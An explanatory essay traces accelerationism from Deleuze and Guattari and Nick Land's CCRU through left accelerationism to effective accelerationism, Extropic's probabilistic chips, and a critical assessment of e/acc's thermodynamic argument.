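# Accelerationism in AI development: its variants and whether its proponents expect a decisive transition

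## Where does accelerationism come from?

Accelerationism is the view that technological and economic change should go faster, or that nobody can stop it and people should embrace it. Since about 2022 the word has mostly meant wanting artificial intelligence to advance as quickly as possible. Many accelerationists have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Some also have in mind superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all such work. The best-known group, effective accelerationism or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022.

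Some people may want faster AI while seeing it as an ordinary technology, like electricity, whose benefits people should not have to wait for. Others may want it because they expect a decisive transition, a change caused by AI that is fast, hard to reverse, and large enough to end normal economic growth or human control of events. Both attitudes have precedents in the history of accelerationism, which began with French philosophers who were trying to work out what to do about capitalism after the uprising of May 1968.

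### A paragraph from 1972

In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari describe capitalism as a force that dissolves codes, the inherited rules that fix what land, goods and people are for. Property becomes something to sell, and work becomes a quantity of labour. They call this loosening "decoding" and the uprooting that accompanies it "deterritorialization". They also describe capitalism as very good at absorbing its opponents. If workers and unions demand a place in the system, it adds a rule for them and continues to make profits while paying wages.

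That leaves a revolutionary with a problem. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market, which Deleuze and Guattari liken to fascist economics. They then ask whether the way out might lie in the opposite direction, further "in the movement of the market, of decoding and deterritorialization". Perhaps the dissolving has not gone far enough. They close with a phrase from Nietzsche, "accelerate the process", and add that "we haven't seen anything yet". (Nietzsche had been writing about the levelling of European man, and markets did not come into it.)

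Accelerationists have quoted this paragraph ever since, usually more confidently than Deleuze and Guattari wrote it. It consists largely of questions and a "perhaps", and the next page moves on to the history of writing. A few pages later they warn that it would be "a serious error" to equate the flows of capitalism with the flows they call schizophrenic, their term for desire that escapes every code. So they thought of speeding up the dissolution of things, and capitalism only as far as it causes this. Later accelerationists split over whether anyone can have that dissolution without capitalism.

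### The Warwick group

Twenty years later, the paragraph's most enthusiastic readers were at the University of Warwick. Sadie Plant, a theorist of digital culture, and Nick Land, a lecturer in philosophy, presented an essay called "Cyberpositive" at a symposium on drug culture in 1992. The essay started from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback associated with the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Negative feedback holds a system steady, as a thermostat does, while positive feedback drives it further and further from where it began. Wiener valued negative feedback, but Plant and Land preferred positive feedback. They found it in markets, which they praised for upsetting every attempt at control.

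The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) formed around Plant in 1995, when Warwick hired her as a research fellow and several of her students followed her from Birmingham. The fullest early account is the music journalist Simon Reynolds's *RENEGADE ACADEMIA* (2009), a feature he wrote in 1999. Plant resigned in March 1997, before the unit's paperwork was finished, and Land ran the unit for its last year at the university. Andrew Benjamin, the philosophy department's director of graduate studies, told Reynolds that the CCRU had never officially existed, although an office there had its name on the door. Reynolds found the members in rooms above a shop in Leamington Spa, surrounded by numerological diagrams. They mixed philosophy with cyberpunk novels, occultism and jungle, a fast style of British dance music.

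Much of this was meant to provoke the academic left. Plant told Reynolds that left-wing critique was never going to get anywhere. Mark Fisher, then a member and later a widely read critic of capitalism, mocked the Marxist hope that capitalism would collapse under its own weight: "Nothing ever died of contradictions!" The group's enthusiasm for markets had limits in conversation, though not in Land's essays. Plant borrowed the historian Fernand Braudel's contrast between free exchange and the centralised power of states and corporations, and she and the others most liked street trading, pirate radio and small record labels.

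### Capital as an intelligence

Land set out the theory before the CCRU existed, in "Machinic Desire" (1993), reprinted in the collection *Fanged Noumena*, and in a talk at Virtual Futures, a Warwick conference, in spring 1994. Land begins *Meltdown*, the text of that talk, by announcing that Earth has fallen to a "technocapital singularity". In writing about technology, a singularity is a point at which change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control, usually because machines have begun to improve themselves. Land's version is the limit towards which markets and technology drive each other.

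The prose is deliberately difficult, but it makes a step-by-step argument that begins with a loop. Competition pushes firms to adopt better machines, which bring in profit that pays for still better machines. Over twenty years later, Land wrote more plainly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* that commerce and industry "mutually excite each other in a runaway process". As the loop tightens, it depends less on anything outside itself, and Land treats this growing independence as automation in the full sense.

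Land thinks the loop produces intelligence. Markets already direct production without anyone in charge, so he counts them as a kind of intelligence, and as they take in computers, they begin to produce more of it. On this view, the AI is the economy as a whole, still under construction, rather than a product that some laboratory will one day deliver. D'Ancona reports in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that Land equates the economy with AI.

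Land's theory treats people as material for the process it describes. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," he wrote in 2017. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who drew on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's hypothesis that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. In this hypothesis, carbon molecules at first depended on the crystals, then gradually took over the copying, and eventually no longer needed them. Moravec thought a similar handover from biology to machines was already under way, and Land uses the analogy to compare human beings to the clay.

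Land's oddest claim, in "Machinic Desire", is that the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space", which has to build itself out of its enemy's resources. Taken literally, this means that a machine that does not yet exist is causing its own past, and Land gives no credible mechanism for that. On a milder reading, investors who expect a technology fund it and so bring it closer. Land gives the example of hype, where a product trades on what it will be later and the anticipation of a trend speeds the trend up. The CCRU used the word "hyperstition" for a belief that helps to make itself true by changing how people act. The milder reading is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't require an intelligence in the future, because a mistaken expectation can move just as much money as a correct one, as speculative bubbles show.

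Land's "Meltdown" also lists a series of thresholds at 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps between them halve each time, from 256 years down to one. If the halving continues indefinitely, the gaps add up to 512 years, so the series ends in 2012. Land gave no measurement that would explain why 1756 or 1884 belongs on the list, and 2012 passed without a singularity. Another of Land's guesses proved much more accurate. When many researchers still wrote AI programs as sets of explicit rules, Land dismissed that approach as merely incremental and expected the explosive progress to come from "connectionist" AI, meaning neural networks, which is what today's leading systems are.

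Critics at the time attacked the claim of inevitability. Judith Williamson, a professor of cultural history, told Reynolds that the Warwick writers had taken ideas about chaos from the natural sciences, applied them to the economy, and so excused themselves from morality. Human will, she said, "is not nothing". Plant's answer, in her book *Zeros + Ones*, was that cultures are too complex for anyone to attribute their changes to people's attempts to cause or prevent them. That is a fair warning to planners, but it doesn't show that attempts at control always fail, and governments have often taxed, rationed and closed markets. Positive feedback doesn't guarantee a particular outcome either, because the process can exhaust what sustains it, as a fire does when it runs out of fuel.

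### A critic supplies the name

The critical theorist Benjamin Noys later named this current accelerationism in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), and meant the name as criticism. *A Marxist heresy?* explains that he applied it to people who think that "we haven't gone fast enough" and that the way out of capitalist speed is more speed. His targets were French books of the 1970s, including *Anti-Oedipus*. The word was already in use. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) traces it to arguments among bloggers in the late 2000s, and the novelist Roger Zelazny had used it in 1967. According to a summary in REF 2021, the official assessment of British university research, Noys objects that accelerationism turns politics into art and replaces critical understanding with a celebration of technology and speed.

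Some of the people the criticism might have embarrassed adopted the label. In May 2013 Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published their *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* on the website Critical Legal Thinking. They wrote as socialists after the financial crisis, and much of their irritation was with the left itself. They thought it had retreated into "folk politics", meaning local projects, street protests and endless assemblies that were no match for a global economy.

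Their main theoretical step is to distinguish speed from acceleration, which for them also involves steering. They concede that capitalism moves fast, but argue that it always stays within the same limits because it develops only what makes a profit. They point to patent wars and to an industry that produces "marginally better consumer gadgetry" where people had once expected space travel. They also note that Keynes forecast a three-hour working day, but work instead spread into the whole of life. In their view, Land mistook capitalism's speed for acceleration.

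Williams and Srnicek wanted to accelerate the development of technology's unused potential, especially its potential to free people from work. They would keep the infrastructure that capitalism has built and turn it "towards common ends", with the help of economic modelling and democratic planning. Their precedent is Project Cybersyn, Chile's attempt to run an economy by computer, which they admit did not succeed. Their medium-term goals are to build an intellectual network modelled on the Mont Pelerin Society, which had prepared the ground for free-market economics; to reform the media; and to rebuild working-class politics. "Never believe that technology will be sufficient to save us," they write. They hope for a great transformation, the end of capitalism, but they expect it to come from political organisation. They describe no technological takeoff, and they discuss automation mainly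 as a threat to wages and a chance to work less.

Land rejects this programme in the 2017 essay. Land argues that the line between capitalism and technological acceleration is "wholly artificial" because whatever reliably feeds acceleration is capital by definition. No evidence could count against this claim, since Land would have to call even a planned economy capital if it sped up technology. The essay did better as a forecast. Land observed that left-accelerationism was already turning back into ordinary socialist politics, and Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, agrees that accelerationist passions have faded, especially on the left.

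By then a younger group online had taken up "unconditional accelerationism", or U/Acc, which rejected the conditions that the left and the right had each placed on acceleration. The left wanted acceleration under collective direction, toward a post-capitalist society. The right, which by now included Land, wanted it under an undemocratic political order that would protect it, with states run like companies. Unconditional accelerationists thought both plans assumed a control over the process that nobody has. The *U/Acc Primer* admits that its position differs little from accelerationism's core observations, and in substance it is Land's position of the 1990s without his later politics. It raises a difficulty for the whole tradition. If nobody can stop or direct the process, there is little point in urging people to speed it up. An accelerationist who campaigns for anything must think that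 human choices affect the pace, and in that case those choices can presumably slow it as well.

Far-right militants use "accelerationism" for a different doctrine, which calls for violence to make society collapse so that they can build a white state on the ruins. In *The no-human future*, Vincent Lê (2026) distinguishes Land's thought from theirs and from that of the technology enthusiasts who have since adopted the term.

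Those enthusiasts are the accelerationists who matter for AI, and some of them acknowledge Land's influence. Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* notes that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint". Their opponents are now AI safety advocates rather than academic Marxists. These advocates think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they want research, rules or a slowdown to prevent it. The research is largely about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. The catastrophe they fear most is an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's future. Much of their funding comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to choose how to do the most good. The founders of effective accelerationism chose their name as a parody of that movement's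 name.

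## Who started effective accelerationism, and is it still a movement?

Effective accelerationism began in May 2022 with a newsletter by four people who used the Twitter names BasedBeffJezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle. BasedBeffJezos, usually shortened to Beff Jezos, was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Hardly anyone knew his identity until December 2023.

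Nadia Asparouhova recounts in *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024) that Verdon introduced e/acc on Twitter as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and invited others to join. She reports that Verdon admits the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly or provocative message. Several people replied by bluntly asking what e/acc was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword.

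### A joke about effective altruism

In a live Twitter audio conversation in March 2023, two of the founders, bayeslord and Verdon, explained how effective accelerationism started. The source is a rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. Bayeslord remembered talking with Verdon at three or four in the morning in audio rooms of five or ten people, perhaps twenty. According to Verdon, they bonded by making fun of effective altruists, AI safety and the "hall monitors" who wanted to run other people's lives. Effective altruism was popular, so "we decided to troll them a bit", and Verdon thought zestular had come up with the name. They called people who wanted to slow technology "decels" and people who feared AI "doomers", and both terms caught on.

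They had serious motives as well. Bayeslord had been worrying about *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It considers whether some future invention might make it easy for a few people to destroy civilisation, and argues that protection against this would take very intensive surveillance and much stronger global government. Bayeslord took this as a recommendation for a worldwide panopticon, though Bostrom also discusses the dangers of such a system. The prospect began to seem real to bayeslord when Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and a large donor to effective altruism, started to gain political influence. Verdon spoke of talented friends who had become depressed about the future after reading too much about AI risk, and had heard of suicides. Verdon wanted to spread an "ideology of positivity" among such people.

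The founders kept their ideas vague, at first unintentionally. Bayeslord said that they were busy and did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals to their critics, so they published a few principles and trusted the right people to understand. As a result, critics had little to attack, but supporters also had little to agree on, which became important once the label spread.

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published the main statement of those principles, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July. They argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours civilisations that capture and use more energy, and they want to hasten Land's "technocapital singularity". So the founders, at least in writing, looked forward to a decisive transition.

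### Investors adopt the label

The other main speaker in the March 2023 conversation was the investor Marc Andreessen, who was not sure of being "a full effective accelerationist" and offered a definition for the founders to check. Andreessen said the trouble since the 1970s has been too little change rather than too much. In this view, slow growth deprives people of improvements they would otherwise have had and makes politics zero-sum, so society should push as hard as it can for more technology and growth. When Andreessen asked, "Is that e/acc?", Verdon replied, "Nailed it."

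Andreessen's definition doesn't mention a singularity, or even AI. Someone who expects AI to matter about as much as electricity could accept all of it. So less than a year after the launch, the founders were welcoming people who also wanted speed but didn't necessarily share their view of where it leads.

The timing helped them. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for at least six months. Over a thousand people, including AI researchers, signed at first. Asparouhova thinks this alone can't explain why e/acc caught on, since many of its new supporters did not work on AI. In her account for The New Atlantis, they were reacting to years of public hostility towards the technology industry, which had grown sharply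 after the 2016 election, and to colleagues who had come to share it. She writes that e/acc was clear about what it opposed but unsure what it supported.

Some of these supporters added "e/acc" to their display names or profiles. Asparouhova lists Andreessen among those who took an interest, along with Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom. By December, "several dozen" prominent Silicon Valley figures were aligning themselves with the movement, according to the Forbes article *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023). Adding the label to a profile takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to the movement's thermodynamic claims, so it shows little more than that the label was fashionable.

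In November 2023 many people online treated a dispute at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a battle between e/acc and effective altruism. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back with a mostly new board. Two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and accelerationists celebrated their departure. But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Altman was also an unlikely hero for e/acc, since he had signed a public statement in May 2023 that AI poses a risk of extinction, and his only known dealings with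 Beff Jezos were some joking exchanges on Twitter.

In an article by Baker-White on 1 December 2023, Forbes named Verdon as the person behind the Beff Jezos account. A forensic laboratory at the University of Colorado Denver had compared recordings of the two voices and supported the match. Forbes said that naming Verdon was in the public interest, while supporters called it doxing, the exposure of someone's identity against their will. Dirt, a culture newsletter, put the account's following at about 67,100 and noted that e/acc calls itself leaderless. Verdon told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the persona was so intense because algorithms amplify intensity. Beff Jezos's posts therefore call for some caution, since Verdon wrote at least some of them for effect. By the end of the month, he was speaking under his own name (Fortune, 2023).

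### What Extropic makes

Forbes also linked the account to Extropic, a company Verdon had founded in 2022, the year e/acc began. Extropic designs AI chips that use heat noise as a source of randomness. *Beff Jezos*, a speaker's biography from Deep Tech Week, puts Extropic's early funding at over $14 million.

An ordinary chip uses energy to hold every bit at 0 or 1. Generative AI needs a lot of randomness, because a model works out how probable various outputs are and then picks among them. An ordinary chip has to calculate the random numbers for this. Extropic instead runs transistors at such low power that heat makes them fluctuate. Its basic circuit, the pbit or probabilistic bit, flickers between 0 and 1, and a programmer can set the probability of each.

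Pbits become useful when they influence one another. *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced Z1, a chip from Verdon's company, Extropic, with 269,568 pbits, each connected to sixteen neighbours. The chip repeatedly redraws each pbit at random, with odds that depend on its neighbours' current values. Physicists call such a network an Ising model, and the repeated redrawing is Gibbs sampling. After enough rounds, the pattern of 0s and 1s across the chip is a random sample from a probability distribution, which the programmer chooses by setting the strengths of the connections. An ordinary processor can do the same, but it has to keep moving numbers to and from memory, which uses most of the energy Extropic hopes to save.

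Z1 is meant to use less than one watt. For suitable tasks, Extropic expects it to be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient as GPUs, the chips that run most AI today. The company has finished the design for manufacture and plans to give customers early access in 2027. So far it has shipped dozens of desktop machines built around X0, a much smaller prototype, for people who want to experiment.

Most current AI systems are transformers, which rely on large matrix multiplications that GPUs do well and Z1 isn't built for. On 4 September 2026, Extropic released its first open model, a cut-down relative of the transformer that fits the chip's sparse connections. The accompanying post, *Z1T* (2026), estimates that a planned system, in which conventional chips handle the steps Z1 can't, would use over 100 times less energy than GPUs. The company calls the work preliminary.

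On 29 July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, partly to bring production to an American factory. The money depends on further agreements and on technical milestones. Nazzaro (2026), in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*, reports that the department will take a minority stake in each firm it funds in this round. In December 2023 the then secretary of commerce, Gina Raimondo, had publicly warned against "effective acceleration" in AI. Verdon's position has shifted too. In the 2023 conversation he described a war of "top down vs bottoms up" with accelerationists on the side of the market, and he now thanks an administration that may become a shareholder. Taking a subsidy doesn't mean accepting control over research, but it does depart from leaving things to the market.

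### How many effective accelerationists are there?

Nobody appears to have published a count of e/acc accounts or a study of how they connect to one another, although a researcher with access to the data could chart how many profiles carried the label over time. There are only loose indications of the movement's size: the tiny audio rooms of 2022, Forbes's several dozen luminaries, and Verdon's 67,100 followers, who presumably included critics and the merely curious. Asparouhova mentions an informal Twitter poll in which e/accs split about evenly between left and right, which gives some indication of their politics in 2023 but not of their number.

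Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, suspects that there are very few e/accs. She wrote about this on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, in June 2026, after discussing with someone which e/accs a planned documentary should include. She had also recently watched *The AI Doc*, a documentary that gives a substantial part to "optimists", with Verdon perhaps on screen the most. Grace could think of very few other notable e/accs, and the three or so she had spoken to each held unusual views of their own. The arguments she heard from e/accs, for example that AI could cure diseases or that technology has generally been good for people, were ones that AI safety advocates also accept, so they couldn't explain the disagreement.

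Grace concludes that e/acc may barely exist, and suggests three reasons it seems to. Its opponents find it so annoying that they keep talking about it, trolls adopt the name because it makes such a good villain, and journalists want colourful people to set against AI safety advocates. She thinks the more important opposition may be someone at OpenAI who has heard a little about AI risk, finds the subject annoying and has never looked into it, but that such a person would be dull to interview.

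Some of this fits the record. The founders did set out to troll, and the musician Grimes told them in March 2023 that they were frightening people at non-profits into calling for regulation. But Grace is judging from a few conversations, and e/accs may not seek her out because she is an AI safety researcher. Her explanation also leaves out the investors, who were neither annoyed opponents nor journalists and who gave the label much of its standing in 2023. Many readers tried to correct her, as she had asked them to.

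One of them remembered large e/acc meetups in London and said they had stopped, although smaller ones continued under other names. This reader considered e/acc a brief meme that had died. Another thought it had faded because it gave people nothing to do. An effective altruist can donate or change careers, but an e/acc who isn't already building technology can mostly just post. These are individual impressions, and an online movement could lose its meetups without losing many members, but nobody in the discussion described e/acc as growing.

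Several others answered that the view is much more common than the name. People whose p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, is close to zero will almost automatically want AI sooner, just as they would want better medicines sooner. They have no particular reason to join a movement or argue about AI risk. A reader who identifies with e/acc reported knowing quite a few others on Twitter (now X) who hold very different beliefs and do not always use the label.

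That reply makes e/acc large by nearly equating it with optimism about technology, and another reader objected to this. The founders look forward to a singularity in their text. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses the fear of extinction, seems to expect AI to be one more technology, so he is an optimist but not an e/acc in the founders' sense.

The same division underlies what Grace found strangest about the movement. At times e/accs seem to hope that AI will be incredibly powerful and destroy us, because it is better than us. At other times they seem to expect AI to be so unimpressive or slow that it is safe, and want it to go a bit faster. Nobody can consistently believe both. Grace allows that AI safety has a similar spread, from people who want AI to stop to people who want the AI company Anthropic to take over the world as fast as possible. One reader asked for examples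 of e/accs who had said that AI would be slow and therefore safe, and the essay gives none. Andreessen's 2023 definition isn't an example either, since it contains no forecast about AI.

The contradiction also disappears if different people hold the two expectations, and the most useful reply divided e/acc into camps in roughly this way. A small camp follows Land and thinks humans deserve to be replaced. A second, around Verdon, compares campaigns against AI with those against nuclear power, which in its view prevented some accidents but worsened global warming. This camp calls for acceleration at all costs because that makes a better meme than what it actually believes. The third and probably largest camp defends open-source software and distrusts concentrated power. It would accept rules for some future, dangerous AI, but sees the rules now proposed as an attempt by governments and big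 companies to take control. A variant of this view, which the reader thought was the majority opinion in China, regards AI regulation as an unfair way to hold China back.

The reader's ranking by size is a guess, but it matches the claim in another reply that e/accs who want technology to transform human beings are few but loud on Twitter, while far more people simply want better medicine, economic growth and a stronger army. If so, most people who want AI to go faster never needed the founders' theory. The founders, Verdon and bayeslord, thought a theory was necessary and looked for one in physics.

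## Does physics support the case for acceleration?

Verdon is a physicist, and the founders of e/acc built their theory on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Free energy is energy that can still do work, such as the energy in sunlight, food or fuel. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a thing are compatible with what an observer can see of it. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy rises in any irreversible process. When a fire or an animal uses free energy, the energy ends up as heat in the surroundings, where it is much harder to use, and entropy rises. Physicists call this dissipation.

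Jezos and bayeslord set out their argument of July 2022 as a list of short points, which they describe as "quickly put together". In order, it comes to this:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter rearranges itself so as to capture more free energy and dissipate it. This is "dissipative adaptation".
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at this.
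3. Life is matter that does it well, because living things feed and multiply, and evolution is a special case of the same principle.
4. Intelligence is a faster form of the adaptation, since it lets living things spot patterns that lead them to resources.
5. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism is the intelligence that shares resources out among them.
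6. People should help this process along, towards the technocapital singularity, and should not try to slow it.

The first two steps rest on published physics, mostly by Jeremy England, then at MIT. The next three extend that physics to biology and economics, and the last is a moral claim.

### What the Crooks relation compares

The founders derive dissipative adaptation from what they call the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". The name runs together two results from the late 1990s, and the one that matters here is the Crooks relation. Crooks (1999), in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation for free energy differences*, explains it with a gas in a cylinder. Someone pushes a piston in at a steady speed, and the gas passes heat to its surroundings through the walls. The molecules move differently each time, so the entropy produced varies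 from run to run. Then someone does the reverse, starting with the compressed gas and pulling the piston out at the same speed. The two sets of runs obey

P(forward, +ω) / P(reverse, −ω) = e^ω

where ω is an amount of entropy in units of Boltzmann's constant, k. The left side compares how often compression produces that amount with how often expansion uses up the same amount. A similar rule holds for any single detailed history of the molecules. If the history releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, it is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as the same history run backwards. (The quantity kT is roughly the energy of one molecule's random thermal motion.) A history that releases 5 kT is about 148 times as likely as its reverse.

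The relation is well established. According to *Thermodynamic work in the quantum regime* (2026), it holds however far a system is from equilibrium, and experimenters have confirmed it in settings ranging from folding RNA molecules to single-electron devices.

However, the Crooks relation compares a process only with its own reverse. Suppose one process releases 10 kT of heat and happens once a century, while another releases 2 kT and happens once a second. Under the relation, the first must run backwards about 22,000 times less often than it runs forwards, and the second about seven times less often. Both can be true while the process that releases less heat is about three billion times more common. So the founders can't conclude from the relation alone that the universe favours whatever dissipates most.

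### The minimum cost of a copy

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied the same idea to things that copy themselves, such as bacteria and some RNA molecules. The derivation starts with one replicator and its ingredients, and ends with two replicators. Over a short interval, the chance that the first one makes a copy is its growth rate g multiplied by the length of the interval. The chance that the new copy falls back into its original ingredients is the decay rate δ multiplied by the same length. The ratio g/δ therefore measures how one-way the copying is. Averaging over all the microscopic histories turns the exact equation into an inequality:

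Q/kT + ΔS/k ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Q is the heat released by making one copy, and ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system. If a replicator grows 1,000 times faster than it decays and its internal entropy doesn't change, each copy has to release at least ln(1,000) kT of heat, or about 6.9 kT. For a ratio of a million, the minimum is about 13.8 kT. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives England's relation from different assumptions about how the particles move, so the relation does not depend on one way of modelling them.

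The result sets a minimum for the heat a replicator must release per copy. A replicator that releases 7 kT per copy and another that releases 7 million kT both satisfy it, and they may grow at exactly the same rate. The founders' reading is partly right, because for a given decay rate, the result allows a replicator that dissipates more heat to grow faster, but the extra heat doesn't make it do so.

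How far real organisms are from the minimum depends on what counts as decay. England estimated that one division of the gut bacterium *E. coli* produces about 330 billion units of entropy. He took decay to mean that every protein bond in the cell breaks spontaneously within the 20 minutes a division takes, and the probability of that puts the minimum at about 67 billion units. The bacterium is then within about a factor of five of the limit, which suggests that thermodynamics shapes how it lives. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, points out that bacteria never decay like this. They die at a rate of about five in 10,000 per generation, and using that rate lowers the minimum to 7.6 units, less than a cell dissipates when it splits one molecule of ATP, which it uses as fuel.

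Kolchinsky also argues that the bound can't link growth to decay even in principle. England's δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into the exact ingredients it came from. If copies did this easily on their own, the ingredients could also assemble themselves by the reverse route without a parent, so the copies would not be self-replicators. Real replicators break down into other waste products, and that process has no fixed relation to how they multiply.

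Some physicists come closer to what the founders want. Piñero and Solé (2018), in *Nonequilibrium Entropic Bounds for Darwinian Replicators*, calculate the minimum energy dissipated by three kinds of replicator and use the results to compare how likely each kind is to appear. But their calculation leaves out competition between the kinds, and they caution that the minimum alone is not sufficient because the energy dissipated also fluctuates.

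### Dissipative adaptation

The founders' best support is a later paper, which they cite. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, do compare different futures. They imagine a collection of particles in contact with a heat bath, while some outside force, such as light or shaking, keeps doing work on it. Then they ask which of two outcomes is likelier after a set time. Their answer has four parts:

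ln(P₁/P₂) = difference in disorder + difference in ease of return + difference in average dissipation − difference in fluctuations

Disorder makes an outcome likelier because more microscopic arrangements correspond to it. Ease of return is the chance that the system goes back to where it started. It also makes an outcome likelier, because the low barriers that make return easy also make the outcome easy to reach. Average dissipation is the average heat released on the way there, and the last term lowers the outcome's likelihood if that heat varies a lot from one history to another. If two outcomes are equal in the first two terms, the one with more reliable dissipation is exponentially likelier.

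The paper shows this with a single particle that can sit in any of three hollows in a row. It starts in the middle, with a barrier of height E on each side. The outside force makes the left hollow and its barrier rise and fall together, so a particle on the left always faces the same climb back as a particle on the right. At its lowest, the left barrier is E/2 high, and a hop to the left releases E/2 of heat. If E is 10 kT, a hop to the left is then about 148 times as likely as a hop to the right, and about 27 times as likely averaged over the whole cycle. A hop to the right releases no heat. So in this model the founders' principle is correct.

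More dissipative outcomes are more likely in the physicists' example because they chose a case where the other terms in their equation cancel. In general those terms don't cancel, and an outcome that dissipates little energy but is easy to reach can be more likely than a highly dissipative one that is hard to reach. Perunov and colleagues write that maximizing average dissipation alone "is not predicted to correspond to a likely outcome". A driven system can also dissipate a great deal of energy in "futile cycles" that return it to where it began. The exact version of their equation also requires the probability of return, which nobody can calculate without knowing the rate of every possible change in the system. They admit that anyone who knew all those rates might as well simulate the whole system.

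England was more cautious still in 2015, in a passage that a commenter quotes below the LessWrong forum essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*. He warned that the likeliest result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". A singer who hits the right note makes a wine glass absorb more and more energy until it breaks, and the pieces then absorb much less. England concluded that nobody can assume in general that dissipation keeps rising over time, yet the movement expects it to do so in civilisation.

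The physicist Jeremy England avoids words like "consciousness" and "information" because he finds them too loaded, according to Nautilus' *How Do You Say Life in Physics* (2016). Jezos and bayeslord, the founders of effective accelerationism, call consciousness "a simple phase transition" that happens once intelligence reaches a sufficient scale, but they give no equation or experiment to support this.

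### From molecules to the universe

Verdon repeated the argument in a December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He said that arrangements of matter that acquire more free energy and dissipate more heat "are exponentially more likely", and gave the example that a person produces far more heat than a rock of similar mass.

Whether a person gives off more heat than a rock depends on the rock. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts, and a dark boulder of the same mass in full sunshine absorbs sunlight and gives it off as heat at about the same rate. Verdon also counted the electricity people use. Including all fuel and electricity, the average is about 2,400 watts per person, so he is right about industrial humanity. But the principle is supposed to explain how humans came to exist, and they lived for most of their history without power stations.

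*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* makes the same point with a tree. The essay finds England's derivation correct but argues that it probably doesn't predict much. A tree turns sunlight into heat, but so does the bare soil beside it. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth and turns all of it into heat without any life. The two planets differ in the chemistry that their conditions allow, and understanding that difference requires studying the chemistry. One commenter objected that these examples were hand-picked, and that some smaller system might well favour complex structures. That is possible, and it would be close to what England set out to show, but the founders need a claim about the whole of history.

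The theory describes systems that an outside force keeps supplying with fresh energy. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does that, so the theory doesn't apply to the universe as a whole. If the universe did favour entropy in the founders' sense, it would favour matter in black holes over life, because black holes produce far more entropy. They account for most of the entropy of everything inside the observable universe. In a comment below the essay, its author imagines a civilisation that uses the whole energy output of the Milky Way and nudges two small black holes apart to stop them merging near an inhabited system. That act would prevent more entropy than the civilisation could produce in many times the present age of the universe.

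Evolution also fits the argument poorly. The adaptation that Perunov and colleagues describe does not require copying or inheritance, and they stress that their argument does not use natural selection. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which often means using less energy. Many bacteria, for example, survive harsh conditions as spores that use almost no energy.

The gap is wider for companies and states. Nobody has measured the microscopic return probabilities of an economy with AI regulation and one without, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The comparison also depends on the time limit in the equation. A burning forest dissipates far more energy than a living one over an afternoon, but the living forest may catch up over several centuries. The physics doesn't specify which time limit to use, so it can't settle whether a patient or a reckless civilisation is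 the more natural outcome.

### The Kardashev scale

The founders want civilisation to capture energy "at grander and grander scales", and e/accs often measure progress towards this on the Kardashev scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 as a way to classify alien civilisations that radio astronomers might detect. In its usual modern form, a Type I civilisation uses as much power as a planet can supply, a Type II civilisation uses the output of its star, and a Type III civilisation uses that of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later filled in the values between the types with a formula:

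K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, which gives a score of about 0.73. Type I is at 10^16 watts, some 500 times as much, and each further type is another ten-billion-fold increase.

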